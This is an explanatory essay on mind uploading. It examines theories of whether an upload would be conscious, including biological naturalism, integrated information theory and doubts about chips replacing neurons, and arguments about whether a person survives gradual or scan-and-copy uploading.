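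His reply defends biological theories of consciousness against the fading argument but gives no reason to believe any of them. It still matters to a patient considering nanotransfer, because if such a theory is correct, the operation could end the patient's experiences without any stage at which they were definitely dimmed. The patient would still describe the view from the window as before.

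## Theories on which an upload would not be conscious

Mogensen shows how someone could resist the replacement argument, but he gives no positive reason to think a perfectly behaved upload might feel nothing. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think consciousness is a process in living tissue, which a computer can only model. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how a machine's physical parts affect one another, whatever program the machine runs. Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith have a more basic doubt, about whether anything made of silicon could do everything a neuron does.

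All of this gives some reason to doubt computational functionalism, the view that running the right computations is enough for consciousness. Most proposals for uploading depend on that view, since the upload would be a program running on an ordinary computer.

### Simulating a mind and producing one

John Searle argued that simulating a mind is different from producing one. A computer model of photosynthesis makes no sugar, because making sugar takes real light and carbon dioxide. Searle thought that consciousness was likewise a biological product, caused by the brain's chemistry, and that a program copies only the abstract pattern of that chemistry. He allowed that some other material might also produce consciousness, but only if it had the same causal powers as the brain.

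Searle also argued that computation depends on an observer but consciousness doesn't. A voltage in a chip counts as a 1 only because engineers treat it as one, whereas a headache hurts whether or not anybody interprets it. If he is right, running a program can't be what makes something conscious.

The photosynthesis argument can be answered in the same way as the simulated rainstorm, because simulating some things does reproduce them. *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an emulated Atari console, on which people can play the original games.

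The argument about observers is harder to answer. Functionalists can say that the voltages in a computer cause one another to change whether or not anyone is observing. But they still need a rule for which bits of matter count as the system's parts. The philosopher Derek Shiller points out that if any way of dividing up matter is allowed, the water in a bucket may briefly have the same functional organisation as a brain. He proposes that a part must play its role through its own causal powers, and he suspects that non-biological systems will often fail this condition.

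Massimo Pigliucci's *Mind uploading: a philosophical counter-analysis* (2014) replies directly to Chalmers. According to an article from the IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technologies, Pigliucci relies partly on the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor helped found the computational theory of mind but later argued that only specialised, self-contained mental processes were computational in any strong sense. Pigliucci counts consciousness among the "global" processes that are not computational in this sense, and concludes that the computational theory can't be a complete account of the mind.

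Pigliucci's claim that thinking isn't computation is a stronger objection to programs that imitate reasoning than to brain emulation. Emulation requires only that neurons behave in ways a computer can calculate, whether or not thoughts follow computational rules. Forecasters can likewise simulate a storm from the behaviour of small volumes of air, even though a storm isn't a computation. Pigliucci's claim counts against uploading only if he adds Searle's claim that the result would be only a simulation.

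### Seth's case from the living body

Searle never explained in detail why living tissue should matter. The neuroscientist Anil Seth tries to do so in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He defends biological naturalism, by which he means that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

His argument starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its own sensory signals and correcting the errors. Suppose your brain expects a heart rate of 60 beats a minute and the signals from your chest indicate 80. If it treats the signals as three times as reliable as the expectation, its best guess is 75, because (60 + 3 × 80) ÷ 4 = 75. It can also remove the error by slowing your heart until the signals match the expectation.

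Seth thinks this second use of prediction, for control, explains a good deal about what experience is like. On his account, vision presents objects in space because visual predictions are about what is out there, while emotions feel good or bad because the predictions behind them are about how well the body is doing. He also thinks the brain may have first evolved to predict because prediction helped keep the body alive.

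Each cell also works to keep itself alive. A neuron constantly rebuilds its own parts and maintains the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Biologists call this self-production *autopoiesis*. Computers don't produce themselves in this way. Seth concludes that nobody can separate the hardware of a living brain from the process that runs on it.

He connects the two halves of the argument with the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things avoid falling apart. An organism has to stay within the small range of conditions in which it can survive, so its sensory signals, s, must not become too surprising. Surprise here is −log p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the organism's model of the world gives to those signals. The organism can't calculate this directly, but it can reduce another quantity, free energy F, which is never smaller than the surprise:

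F ≥ −log p(s).

Under some simplifying assumptions, reducing F amounts to reducing errors in prediction. Physicists also use a quantity called free energy to describe metabolism. Seth suggests that the two quantities may in some sense be the same, which would make perceiving and staying alive parts of one physical process. He acknowledges that researchers still dispute the principle's larger claims and what the equivalence means.

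Seth's account gives a good reason to provide an upload with a body, which Sandberg and Bostrom already planned to do, but it is less clear why the body has to be alive. An upload with a simulated heart would make the same predictions about its heart rate and correct the same errors. Seth would say that the upload is in no real danger, since the simulated heart can't kill the computer, but he doesn't show that predictions are felt only when the danger is real. Only the claim that experience depends on living material rules out a conscious upload, and Seth says that this is harder to defend than the claim that we can understand human experience only by considering the living body.

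Seth also points out that every known conscious system is alive. But these systems are also all made of carbon compounds, and he accepts that living things made of something else might be conscious. The known cases therefore can't show by themselves which of their shared features are necessary for consciousness.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Johannes Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. One of Seth's examples supports this objection. The researcher Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure computer chips, and some of them worked only with a particular physical layout, or only at a particular room temperature. Their function depended closely on their material, as a neuron's does, but they were not alive.

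The biochemist Nick Lane suggests, more specifically, that feeling has its physical basis in the electrical potentials that cells maintain across their membranes through metabolism. In complex animals, he gives the main role to mitochondria, the structures that release energy inside cells, and he argues that anaesthetics work by disrupting them. This at least answers Chalmers's complaint that nobody has identified a difference in principle between neurons and silicon. One reply is that if mitochondrial fields affect how neurons fire, an emulation can include the effect. Lane's view threatens uploading only if consciousness requires the real field even when a model reproduces all its effects on the neurons.

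A biological naturalist also has to say what happens to a patient's experience halfway through the gradual replacement of neurons with chips. Seth borrows a reply from Ned Block, who thinks the replacement argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on the material, then the patient's experience does change as the chips go in, without the patient necessarily noticing. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't describe the patient's experience when half the neurons are gone. Seth's view doesn't either, because he deliberately leaves open what distinguishes conscious living systems from unconscious ones. He calls his case "not watertight". In an interview with Nautilus, he repeated that simulating a brain on today's computers is not the same as creating a conscious system, but added that he might be wrong.

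### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that most uploads would not be conscious, though it doesn't require a conscious system to be alive. It starts from features that its supporters think every experience has, such as unity, and derives what a physical system would need to have experiences with those features. The result is a measure, Φ (phi), of how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole.

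The pair of switches from the discussion of organisational invariance shows roughly how the measure works. At each tick, A moves to B's previous position and B moves to the opposite of A's. If we cut B's influence on A, A's next position becomes random. The pair's present state gave that position a probability of 1 before the cut and gives it a probability of ½ afterwards, so the cut destroys log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit of information. Cutting A's influence on B also destroys 1 bit. The score depends on the cut that destroys the least information, so the pair scores above zero. If B's position depended on an outside signal instead of on A, cutting A's influence on B would destroy no information, and the pair would score zero. For the same reason, a network in which signals only move forwards scores zero, however large it is.

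Under IIT, a brain emulation would not score highly just because it describes billions of neurons that influence one another in both directions. In an ordinary computer, those neurons are numbers in memory, which a processor updates a few at a time. The score depends instead on the computer's transistors and the wires between them, which stay the same whether the program models a brain or a company's payroll. A clock that drives the other circuits and receives nothing back from them would be enough to give the whole machine a score of zero.

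Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch write in *Consciousness* (2014) that a simulated brain has only simulated causal power, just as a simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space around the computer. The computer is real, but its structure differs from the brain's.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through an example small enough to calculate. They simulated a system of four logic gates, called PQRS, on a simple general-purpose computer of 117 gates, which did everything that PQRS did. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will that applies IIT, reports the scores. PQRS was a single integrated system with a score above zero, while the computer as a whole scored zero. Small parts of the computer, such as the clock and memory registers, scored above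 zero, but their structure was trivial and would have been the same whichever system the computer was simulating.

Findlay and colleagues conclude that, if IIT is true, a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons, without having the person's experience. They say the result doesn't depend on the size of either system. They set aside quantum computers and fully neuromorphic ones, whose physical components work and connect as neurons do. Tononi and Koch have said that a neuromorphic device with connections and activity like the brain's would be conscious, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with the right causal structure would be too.

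IIT therefore conflicts with Chalmers's view less than it first seems to. In his main thought experiment, a chip replaces each neuron and passes signals to its neighbours. Under IIT, the resulting system could be conscious if each chip acts as a single unit, as a neuron does. If each chip is a tiny conventional computer, the units in the analysis might instead be its transistors, and the answer could be different.

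Another example from the theory's supporters is also weaker evidence against Chalmers's view than it appears. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three devices that count coins, each with three on-off units and so eight overall states. Each coin moves a device on by one state, and all three devices go through the same cycle and give the same output. But their units are connected differently, so IIT assigns them different structures. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a classification of objections to machine consciousness, notes that one of the devices splits into two separate systems. The example counts against the view that matching behaviour and overall states are enough for matching consciousness. Chalmers's principle requires each part to have a counterpart that follows the same rule, and these devices don't meet that condition.

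Chalmers and supporters of IIT disagree mainly about programs run on ordinary computers. Chalmers thinks such a program can have a brain's causal organisation, because each neuron corresponds to a place in memory and changes in one place cause changes in others through the processor. He thinks this is true even of a slow version in which one worker updates written records. Supporters of IIT deny that influence passing through a shared processor is the kind that matters for consciousness.

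### Objections to scoring the hardware

A functionalist can object that treating the transistors as the system's units is a choice made by someone outside the system. IIT's rule is to analyse the system at whatever scale gives the highest score. That makes the choice less arbitrary, but only for people who already accept that the score measures consciousness. Searle had a related objection, that information always depends on an observer. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) describes Koch and Tononi's reply to him, that integrated information consists of differences that matter to the system itself.

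Critics also doubt that anyone could test the theory. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes two three-bit circuits that could run the same electronic tollbooth. Their internal states match exactly, but one circuit uses feedback and scores above zero, while the other sends signals only forwards and scores zero. They always open the barrier at the same moment, so their behavior could not reveal that one was conscious and the other wasn't. The critics argue that if removing a mechanism changes no response, no experiment that relies on responses could show that consciousness needs that mechanism.

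Supporters of IIT accept that the two circuits would behave identically. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that, according to the theory, whether a system is conscious depends on its causal structure and not on what it does. Supporters can still test the theory on people, whose reports we already trust, and then apply it to machines. This is reasonable, but it means relying on the theory most in cases where nobody can check it, such as uploads.

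In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that integrated information theory would count a two-dimensional grid of simple components as conscious, although the grid does nothing intelligent, but not the same components arranged in a line. Tononi accepted this. Aaronson admires his consistency but sees the grid as a reason to re-examine the grounds for believing the theory. Someone who finds conscious grids absurd will have little reason to avoid an upload because of its Φ. But functionalists who accept that a clerk with a filing system could sustain a mind can't easily reject a theory for having odd consequences.

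Partly replaced brains are also a bigger problem for IIT than for biological naturalism. IIT implies that consciousness would fade as neurons were moved one by one into a simulation, leaving the patient in the position of Chalmers's Joe. Mogensen avoids this problem by holding that it is indeterminate whether Joe still has his old experience. IIT's supporters can't easily say the same, because under IIT every physical arrangement has an exact score. They have to accept that a person's experience could shrink, or break up suddenly, without the person noticing. Many of them will accept this, since they already believe that what a system does doesn't determine what it experiences.

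### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

The replacement argument assumes that a chip could have all the same effects as a neuron. Rosa Cao doubts this in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). Neuroscientists now think that a neuron does a great deal more than collect electrical signals and either fire or not, and Cao argues that evolution has thoroughly mixed its information processing with the functions that keep it alive.

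Nitric oxide is one of her examples. Most neurotransmitters cross a narrow gap from one cell to the next, but nitric oxide is a gas that passes through cell membranes and affects any sensitive cell nearby. A replacement chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Another example is ATP, which supplies cells with energy but which neurons also use as a signal. Seth adds a study suggesting that some spikes help protect a neuron from the build-up of damaging chemicals. A chip that didn't need this protection would fire those spikes only if its designers made it imitate the needs of a cell.

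It isn't even clear what the chip should replace. A single branch of a neuron sometimes releases neurotransmitter without affecting the rest of the cell. Support cells called astrocytes help control some behaviour in fruit flies, including startle responses. Neurons also change as they work, so Cao thinks a true replacement would have to change in the same ways and respond differently afterwards. It would also have to do this at the right speed, since much of what a brain does depends on timing.

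Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), a philosopher of biology, thinks that artificial parts would inevitably work differently from living ones, though he acknowledged in a talk at New York University that replacement arguments have great intuitive force. According to Seth, he points to metabolism, fine timing and the electromagnetic fields through which neurons affect their neighbours. If he is right, a patient whose neurons were gradually replaced would begin to behave differently during the operation, and nobody would have to explain how consciousness could disappear while behaviour stayed the same.

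None of this contradicts organisational invariance, as Cao says. She questions only whether two such different materials could have the same organisation. If they can't, no upload would meet the principle's condition.

Functionalists usually answer that a finer simulation can add whatever is missing. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers gave "seat-of-the-pants estimates" of how long this would take. He guessed that people would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for any remaining structure inside neurons that matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

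This answer works better for a complete emulation than for a chip in a living brain. The chip has to deal with gas drifting through living tissue, whereas a complete emulation can calculate how the gas spreads. The difficulty is then the amount of computing required. Cao notes how much it takes to simulate a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond. If a faithful emulation needed that level of detail throughout the brain, it might be impossible to run one with the time and matter available, even though a computer could do it in theory. *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, a forum post, raises a similar objection about speed. A program might reproduce what the brain's electric fields do, but the author doubts that it could do so in the same amount of time.

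An emulation probably doesn't need every molecule, though. Caffeine blocks one of the brain's chemical signals, and coffee drinkers remain conscious and recognisably themselves. Healthy brains keep working as temperature, blood sugar and hormones change throughout the day. So a person's mind can survive many small departures from its neurons' exact causal roles. But it might not survive losing hundreds of chemical signals at once, and Cao's examples make it more likely that a model of only spikes and synapses would leave out something important.

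Seth describes new measures of *causal closure*, which test whether a system's large-scale behaviour depends only on its large-scale states. Engineers design computers to have this property, so that a program runs the same way whatever its individual electrons are doing. If neurons turned out to be closed in this sense, a model of them could leave out the chemistry inside. Seth expects that brains may be only partly closed, or not closed at all.

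If Cao is right that artificial parts can't do the neurons' job, the failure should show in the upload's behavior, perhaps as confusion, seizures or a change of character. That might reassure a prospective patient. By contrast, uploads that Seth or Tononi would consider unconscious might behave perfectly.

### What hardware an upload would need

These views give different advice to anyone choosing a machine to be uploaded to.

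| View | Ordinary digital computer | Neuromorphic hardware | Living or lifelike material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational invariance | Suitable if the program has the brain's organisation | Suitable on the same condition | Suitable on the same condition |
| Integrated information theory | Unsuitable, whatever the program | Suitable if its physical connections resemble the brain's | Suitable on the same condition |
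| Biological naturalism | Probably unsuitable | Suitable only on weaker versions | Possibly suitable |
| Doubts about copying neurons | Suitable only if it can simulate enough of the chemistry in time | Perhaps better at timing, but still lacks the chemistry | Most likely to work |

On the weaker versions of biological naturalism that Seth lists, consciousness might depend on continuous changes, electric fields or exact timing, none of which is part of digital computation as such. Some neuromorphic chips use continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros and might have the necessary properties. Or consciousness might depend on what Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls *mortal computation*, in which a program can't be separated from the particular hardware it runs on. Digital computers use energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, so that any machine can run the same program.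 Brains use so little energy that they probably don't work this way, but that shows only that they compute differently. A less efficient machine might still carry out the same steps, and its inefficiency would matter only if consciousness depends on efficiency itself.

A few researchers think consciousness depends on quantum effects. If they are right, an upload might need to run on a quantum computer to be conscious, or on hardware that reproduces the particular effects found in the brain.

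IIT sets the most exact hardware requirement of these theories. The hardware would need physical connections that did the same work as the hundreds of trillions of synapses in a human brain. This is difficult with present chips because their wiring runs mostly in two dimensions. Many designs save wiring by sending the signals of many artificial neurons along shared digital links, and such a chip might not be conscious under IIT for the same reason that an ordinary computer would not be. In gradual uploading, the theory implies that devices that stayed in the brain and took over each neuron's connections might preserve consciousness, while devices that sent the processing to an outside computer by radio would gradually end it.

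Someone who wanted to be safe whichever theory is right would choose the hardware most like a brain. On the view Seth favours, the machine would have to maintain and rebuild itself as an organism does, and it would need a body that depended on its success. Such an upload would probably be harder to speed up or copy than a program, and it could die if it failed to maintain itself.

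## The argument that a person survives gradual uploading

Even if the doubts about consciousness are mistaken and a faithful upload has experiences exactly like the original person's, it could still be a different person, as a molecule-for-molecule twin would be. The original person survives only if something links the one who entered the procedure to the one who came out, and philosophers disagree about what that link must be.

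### Psychological theories of identity

John Locke described a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. He took this to mean that you are the same person as anyone whose past you are conscious of. Thomas Reid found a problem with this in 1785. In his example, an old general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a schoolboy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. If memory determines who is the same person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy. This is impossible because identity is transitive (if a = b and b = c, then a = c).

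The usual repair relies on a chain of memories. Two stages of a life are directly connected if the later one remembers the earlier one, carries out its intentions or keeps its character. They are psychologically continuous if a series of overlapping connections joins them, even if the later one doesn't remember the earlier one, so the general is continuous with the boy through the officer.

Psychological theories differ over what must cause these connections. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber describes a wide version, which allows any cause, and a narrow version, which requires a single continuing brain to support the person's mental life throughout. A scan sent to a computer could satisfy the wide version but not the narrow one. Weber considers the narrow version the closest thing to a standard view. Biological theories, the main rivals to both, hold that a person is a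 living organism, or depends on one, and lasts only as long as it does.

Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological theory of personal identity and 17 per cent a biological one. One question was about a teletransporter that destroys someone's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter, though none was about uploading. Of all those surveyed, 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. Among supporters of psychological theories, the figures were 67 and 22 per cent. Chalmers himself leans towards a psychological theory but is unsure.

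### Replacing Dave a hundredth at a time

Chalmers's main argument for survival doesn't depend on any of these theories. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job. After 100 months, no neurons are left. Dave₀ is Dave before the first operation, and Daveₙ is the person in his place after n months.

1. For every n from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
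2. If that is so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.

The second premise applies the transitivity of identity a hundred times. The first premise is plausible because it is hard to see how changing a hundredth of a brain could turn its owner into someone else. A hundredth is about 860 million neurons, but the surgeons could take smaller steps, down to one neuron at a time. Anyone who still rejected the premise would have to say that replacing a single neuron can end a person's life. Chalmers adds that if so, the everyday death of neurons might be killing people without their knowing it.

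At least one philosopher, Michael Hauskeller, accepts this consequence. According to Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* (2013), he thinks it conceivable that replacing certain neurons would suddenly switch off the person. *Downloading Hauskeller* is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that a particular set of neurons might be crucial. That idea is less arbitrary than saying that the person dies once the number of replaced neurons reaches some threshold. But the chips do everything the crucial neurons did, so Hauskeller's defenders need to explain what else those neurons contributed.

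### Whether it is a slippery slope

Like the simplest version of the replacement argument for consciousness, this argument has the same form as the faulty proof that a single grain of sand is a heap. Each of Dave's operations seems harmless, but that alone can't show that a hundred of them are harmless together.

One alternative is that identity becomes indeterminate. Dave₅ is definitely Dave and Dave₁₀₀ definitely isn't, but for some months in between there is no fact of the matter. Most people find this very hard to believe about themselves. Weber suggests that this is because people usually imagine their own future from the inside, and nobody can imagine having a borderline case of an experience. Indeterminate survival would then seem impossible even if it were possible.

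Another option is to drop identity and say that survival comes in degrees. Each Daveₙ survives to a large degree as the next one, but to a smaller degree as later ones. The second premise then fails, because "survives to a large degree" isn't transitive. If each operation preserved 99 per cent of whatever makes Dave who he is, and the losses compounded, about 37 per cent would remain after 100 operations (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If each operation instead removed a hundredth of the original amount, nothing would remain. Chalmers objects that nobody has given a reason to think that Dave is gradually dying rather than existing throughout. The calculations don't provide a reason, because they are based on the assumption that something is lost when a new part does the old part's job.

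Wiley and Koene (2016) reject the comparison with heaps in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. Everyone agrees that one grain isn't a heap, so the only puzzle is where the change happens. With uploading, people disagree about whether the start and end of the process differ at all. This is a fair defence of the conclusion, since the heap example doesn't show that Dave has died, but it doesn't repair the argument. An optimist still needs an independent reason to think the person at the end is the same.

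### The comparison with ordinary brains

Chalmers gives a biological reason to think a person would survive gradual uploading. Brains replace their own matter over a period of years, so if gradual replacement killed people, it would already be killing everyone.

The comparison is good for molecules but poor for whole cells. The textbook chapter *Personal identity* points out that neurons in the cerebral cortex don't regenerate, although the connections between them keep changing. So someone can consistently say that people survive a change of molecules because their neurons persist, but wouldn't survive losing the neurons. Brain surgery gives some evidence against this. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and Wiley and Koene note that doctors and families say without hesitation that the patient survived. A person can evidently survive losing a vast number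 of their original neurons, but it doesn't follow that they could survive losing the other half as well.

Ordinary turnover also replaces like with like. *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater 2021) mentions a common assumption that an object can change its parts only for others of the same type: a river can change its water, but it must still be made of water. People don't apply this rule strictly to themselves. Conscious Entities observes that nobody would doubt the identity of someone with an artificial eye, or even an electronic hippocampus (part of the brain that helps form memories). But these patients' brains are still mostly living, so a biological theorist can accept both cases.

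Turnover therefore refutes the idea that a person has to keep the same matter, but it is a much weaker objection to the idea that a person has to stay biologically alive. Even the requirement to stay alive doesn't always rule out gradual replacement. As Weber points out, the standard biological theory doesn't treat the brain as essential to the organism's survival, so a person whose brain was replaced with silicon inside a living body could still be the same organism. On that theory, the person would stay with the body if the upload later moved out of it.

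### An unbroken stream of consciousness

Chalmers's second argument gives a positive reason to believe that Dave survives. The surgeons now replace his neurons over several hours, one at a time or in small groups, while he is awake.

1. Dave's consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next, because replacing so few neurons doesn't interrupt it.
2. If it is continuous from each moment to the next, it is continuous throughout the operation.
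3. If it is continuous throughout, there is a single stream of consciousness.
4. If there is a single stream of consciousness, the original person survives.

This argument is less like the paradox of the heap. "Continuous throughout" means only that there is no break at any point, so the second step is nearly true by definition. The first step follows if the chips preserve consciousness, and the third seems safe as long as the stream doesn't split. Only the fourth step concerns identity.

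The philosopher Barry Dainton defends a similar claim in *The Phenomenal Self*. He argues that we can easily imagine surviving the most dramatic changes in our psychology as long as our streams of consciousness continue, so a continuous stream is a better guide to survival than memory or character. In *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, Dainton and Bayne apply this idea to a puzzle from Bernard Williams. You learn that tomorrow someone will replace your memories with somebody else's and then torture you. On a psychological theory the victim won't be you, yet most people would still be afraid. If your stream of consciousness could continue through the loss of your memories, the fear makes sense, because you would feel the pain.

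Dreamless sleep is a difficulty for the argument, because it interrupts the stream of consciousness and people still survive it. Dainton responds by treating a person as a system of capacities for experience. These capacities last through the night, and if they had been active the whole time, they would have produced one continuous stream. On this view, a patient could survive gradual replacement under anaesthetic as well as awake. Dainton thinks that gradual uploading preserves the person but scan-and-copy uploading doesn't, because no lasting capacity for experience connects the destroyed brain to the computer.

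In *Persistence Without Personhood*, Gottlieb (2021) denies that a continuous stream of consciousness is enough for someone to survive as the same person. He argues that a subject of experience need not be a person, so the subject could continue when the person did not. This is a problem for the fourth step as it stands, but a smaller one for uploading. A faithful upload would also keep Dave's memories, reasoning and character, and Chalmers relies most on continuity of consciousness when other kinds of psychological continuity accompany it.

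With that addition, the stream argument is better than the hundred-month argument, because it explains why the small steps are harmless rather than relying on their seeming harmless.

### Speeding up to an instant

If Dave survives an operation that lasts years, it is hard to see why one that lasts hours should kill him. Chalmers shortens the operation to minutes, to seconds, and finally to instant uploading, which replaces the whole brain at once. His argument that Dave survives instant uploading has two premises: Dave survives gradual uploading, and if he survives that, he survives instant uploading.

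The stream argument doesn't extend that far. Replacing 86 billion neurons in 100 months means replacing about 330 a second. Doing it in a day takes about a million a second, and doing it in an hour takes about 24 million, or less than 0.03 per cent of the brain each second. But if a moment of experience lasts a tenth of a second, a ten-second upload would replace 1 per cent of the brain in each moment, a one-second upload 10 per cent, and an instant upload all of it between one moment and the next. Chalmers concedes that the case for continuity becomes less secure once large enough parts of the brain are replaced at a time, but he finds it hard to see why an upload that takes seconds should be fatal if one that takes minutes isn't.

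Chalmers thinks the best reply for a pessimist is that the intermediate stages matter. In the ancient puzzle of the ship of Theseus, sailors replace a ship's planks one by one, and most people say that it is still the same ship at the end, whereas a duplicate built from scratch is a different ship. Chalmers doubts that this tells us much about people, because the answer for the ship may depend partly on how we choose to use words.

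Goldwater thinks the word "uploading" has obscured the difference between replacing the parts of a brain, which sends nothing anywhere, and uploading in the usual sense, which transmits information to a separate machine. He compares gradual uploading to "gradual faxing", since slowly replacing every bit of a sheet of paper would not send anyone a fax. This is a strong objection to arguing directly from gradual replacement to scan-and-copy uploading. It is weaker against replacing all the neurons at once where they are, since that also replaces parts. Chalmers needs a further argument to show that a person would also survive being uploaded to a separate computer.

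### Wiley and Koene's case for treating the methods alike

Wiley and Koene give that further argument by comparing three methods of uploading. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that each method works perfectly and produces the same network of artificial neurons, identical down to the last atom. Gradual replacement builds the network inside the skull a little at a time, while scan-and-copy uploading builds it elsewhere from a record of the brain. Instant replacement is an intermediate case in which artificial neurons take over from all the living ones at once when someone flips a master switch.

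Wiley and Koene first compare instant replacement with scan-and-copy uploading. One apparent difference is that scan-and-copy uploading moves the mind to another place. But an artificial neuron can't occupy the same space as the living one, so even replacement inside the skull moves each neuron's work by perhaps 10 to 100 microns. Across the brain's 86 billion neurons, those shifts add up to about 900 to 9,000 kilometres. If distance matters to survival, either there is a sharp limit somewhere between microns and metres, or the result becomes more of a new person as the distance grows. A sharp limit looks arbitrary, and they can't make sense of a procedure that creates 30 per cent of a new person.

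They then compare instant with gradual replacement in the same way. Speed could matter only if there were a fatal rate of replacement or a gradual blend of two people, but the finished brain would be exactly the same at any speed, so no measurement of it could reveal the difference. They conclude that the theory on which neither distance nor speed matters is simpler, so gradual and scan-and-copy uploading must either both preserve the person or both fail to. They think both succeed. They reply to the concern about the stream of consciousness that the stream might survive an instant replacement too, or might not exist at all.

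The point about distance is convincing, since a few microns hardly seem to matter. But the argument relies heavily on the finished brains being identical, which is a weaker reason than it looks, because whether something is the same object as an earlier one usually depends on how it came about. Examining the finished object may not reveal that history.

### Surviving one method but not the other

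Weber builds his reply on this. He defends *selective optimism*, the view that a person could survive gradual replacement but not instant replacement or scan-and-copy uploading. Trees and cars survive gradual changes of parts. But if we destroyed and replaced every cell of a tree in the same instant, we would say a new tree had replaced the old one.

He explains the difference with *immanent causation*, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. A statue is here today because it was here yesterday. If sculptors gathered the dust of a lost Michelangelo statue and arranged it exactly as before, they would make a replica, because their work, rather than the statue's own continued existence, would explain its shape. In gradual replacement, the parts already in the brain are the main cause of its next state. Each new chip soon becomes one of those established parts and helps the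 brain absorb the next chip.

Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part becomes established after three units of time. He measures immanent causation by the share of parts that are established. If one part changes per unit of time, the share stays at 97 per cent. At five parts it is 85 per cent, at ten it is 70 per cent, and if all the parts change at once it is zero. In general, if a part takes time k to become established and the whole replacement takes time T, the share is 1 − k/T. If a chip took one minute to become established in a brain, the share would be about 98 per cent for an upload lasting an hour, 50 per cent for one lasting two minutes, and zero for one lasting a minute or less.

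So the argument from speed could stop at some point for a non-arbitrary reason. But Weber doesn't give enough detail to locate that point, because he doesn't say how long a chip would take to become established or what share would be enough. He accepts that his view requires either a sharp cut-off or a range of borderline cases, and replies that anyone who thinks trees survive gradual but not instant replacement has already accepted one or the other.

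From this, Weber argues that gradual uploading leaves the person with one continuing brain, which slowly turns from tissue to silicon, while the other two methods destroy one brain and start another. On the narrow psychological theory, this means the person survives only gradual uploading. The difference doesn't matter on the wide theory, because a scan also causally connects the old brain to the new one. Weber concludes that it is reasonable to think the methods differ in a way that may matter, but he doesn't claim to have shown that people would survive one and not the others. He would choose the gradual method himself, and doesn't think this would be irrational.

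He has the stronger argument in the exchange with Wiley and Koene, who showed that it is hard to draw a line between the methods, but not that no line exists. His positive case is less secure because it depends on the narrow theory, and he gives little reason to prefer that theory beyond its popularity and intuitive appeal.

### Keeping the type and losing the token

The philosopher Mark Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, thinks that optimists and pessimists about scan-and-copy uploading are each right about one kind of identity. A page may contain twenty printed instances, or tokens, of the single word "the", which is the type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet*, a token, is gone, but the play, a type, survives. Walker holds that a person is likewise both a type and a token, so scanning and destroying a brain ends the token while the type continues in the upload.

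Walker's best evidence is a thought experiment. Aliens tell you that in less than twelve hours you will have a stroke that destroys many of your memories and dulls your mind. They can't prevent it, but they can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of the two bodies survives. Most of the people he asked preferred the replica. He rules out unselfish motives by stipulating that you care only about yourself and would rather live with the stroke than die. He thinks the choice then makes sense only if you believe you would survive as the replica.

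The same people might refuse to use a teletransporter if it only saved them three weeks in a spaceship. Walker considers both choices reasonable, because losing the token is a real loss that a large enough benefit can outweigh. He thinks uploading might offer such a benefit, since people could keep backups of themselves and greatly enhance their minds.

An informal poll about aliens isn't much evidence, and some people may have chosen the replica because they thought it the better life to leave behind, despite the instructions. The survival of a type also poses a problem, because an exact twin is another token of the same type, yet few people would be content to die just because their twin lived on. Walker has shown how something valuable could survive scan-and-copy uploading, but not that it is what people fear losing when they die. Gradual replacement might avoid this problem, because the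 token could survive as well if a continuing body can change its parts.

### Why gradual uploading is the safest form

Chalmers is confident that "the safest form of uploading is gradual uploading", and reasonably confident that people would survive it. He also leans towards optimism about instant and scan-and-copy uploading, but would hesitate before undergoing a destructive version of either. His preference makes sense even for someone who can't decide between the theories. If the wide psychological theory is true, a person survives any accurate method. If the narrow theory or Dainton's is true, they can survive gradual uploading but not scan-and-copy uploading. If Wiley and Koene are right, neither method is better. Gradual uploading is therefore no worse on any of these views if its result is equally accurate, but in practice it might be less accurate because faults could accumulate over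 a long series of replacements.

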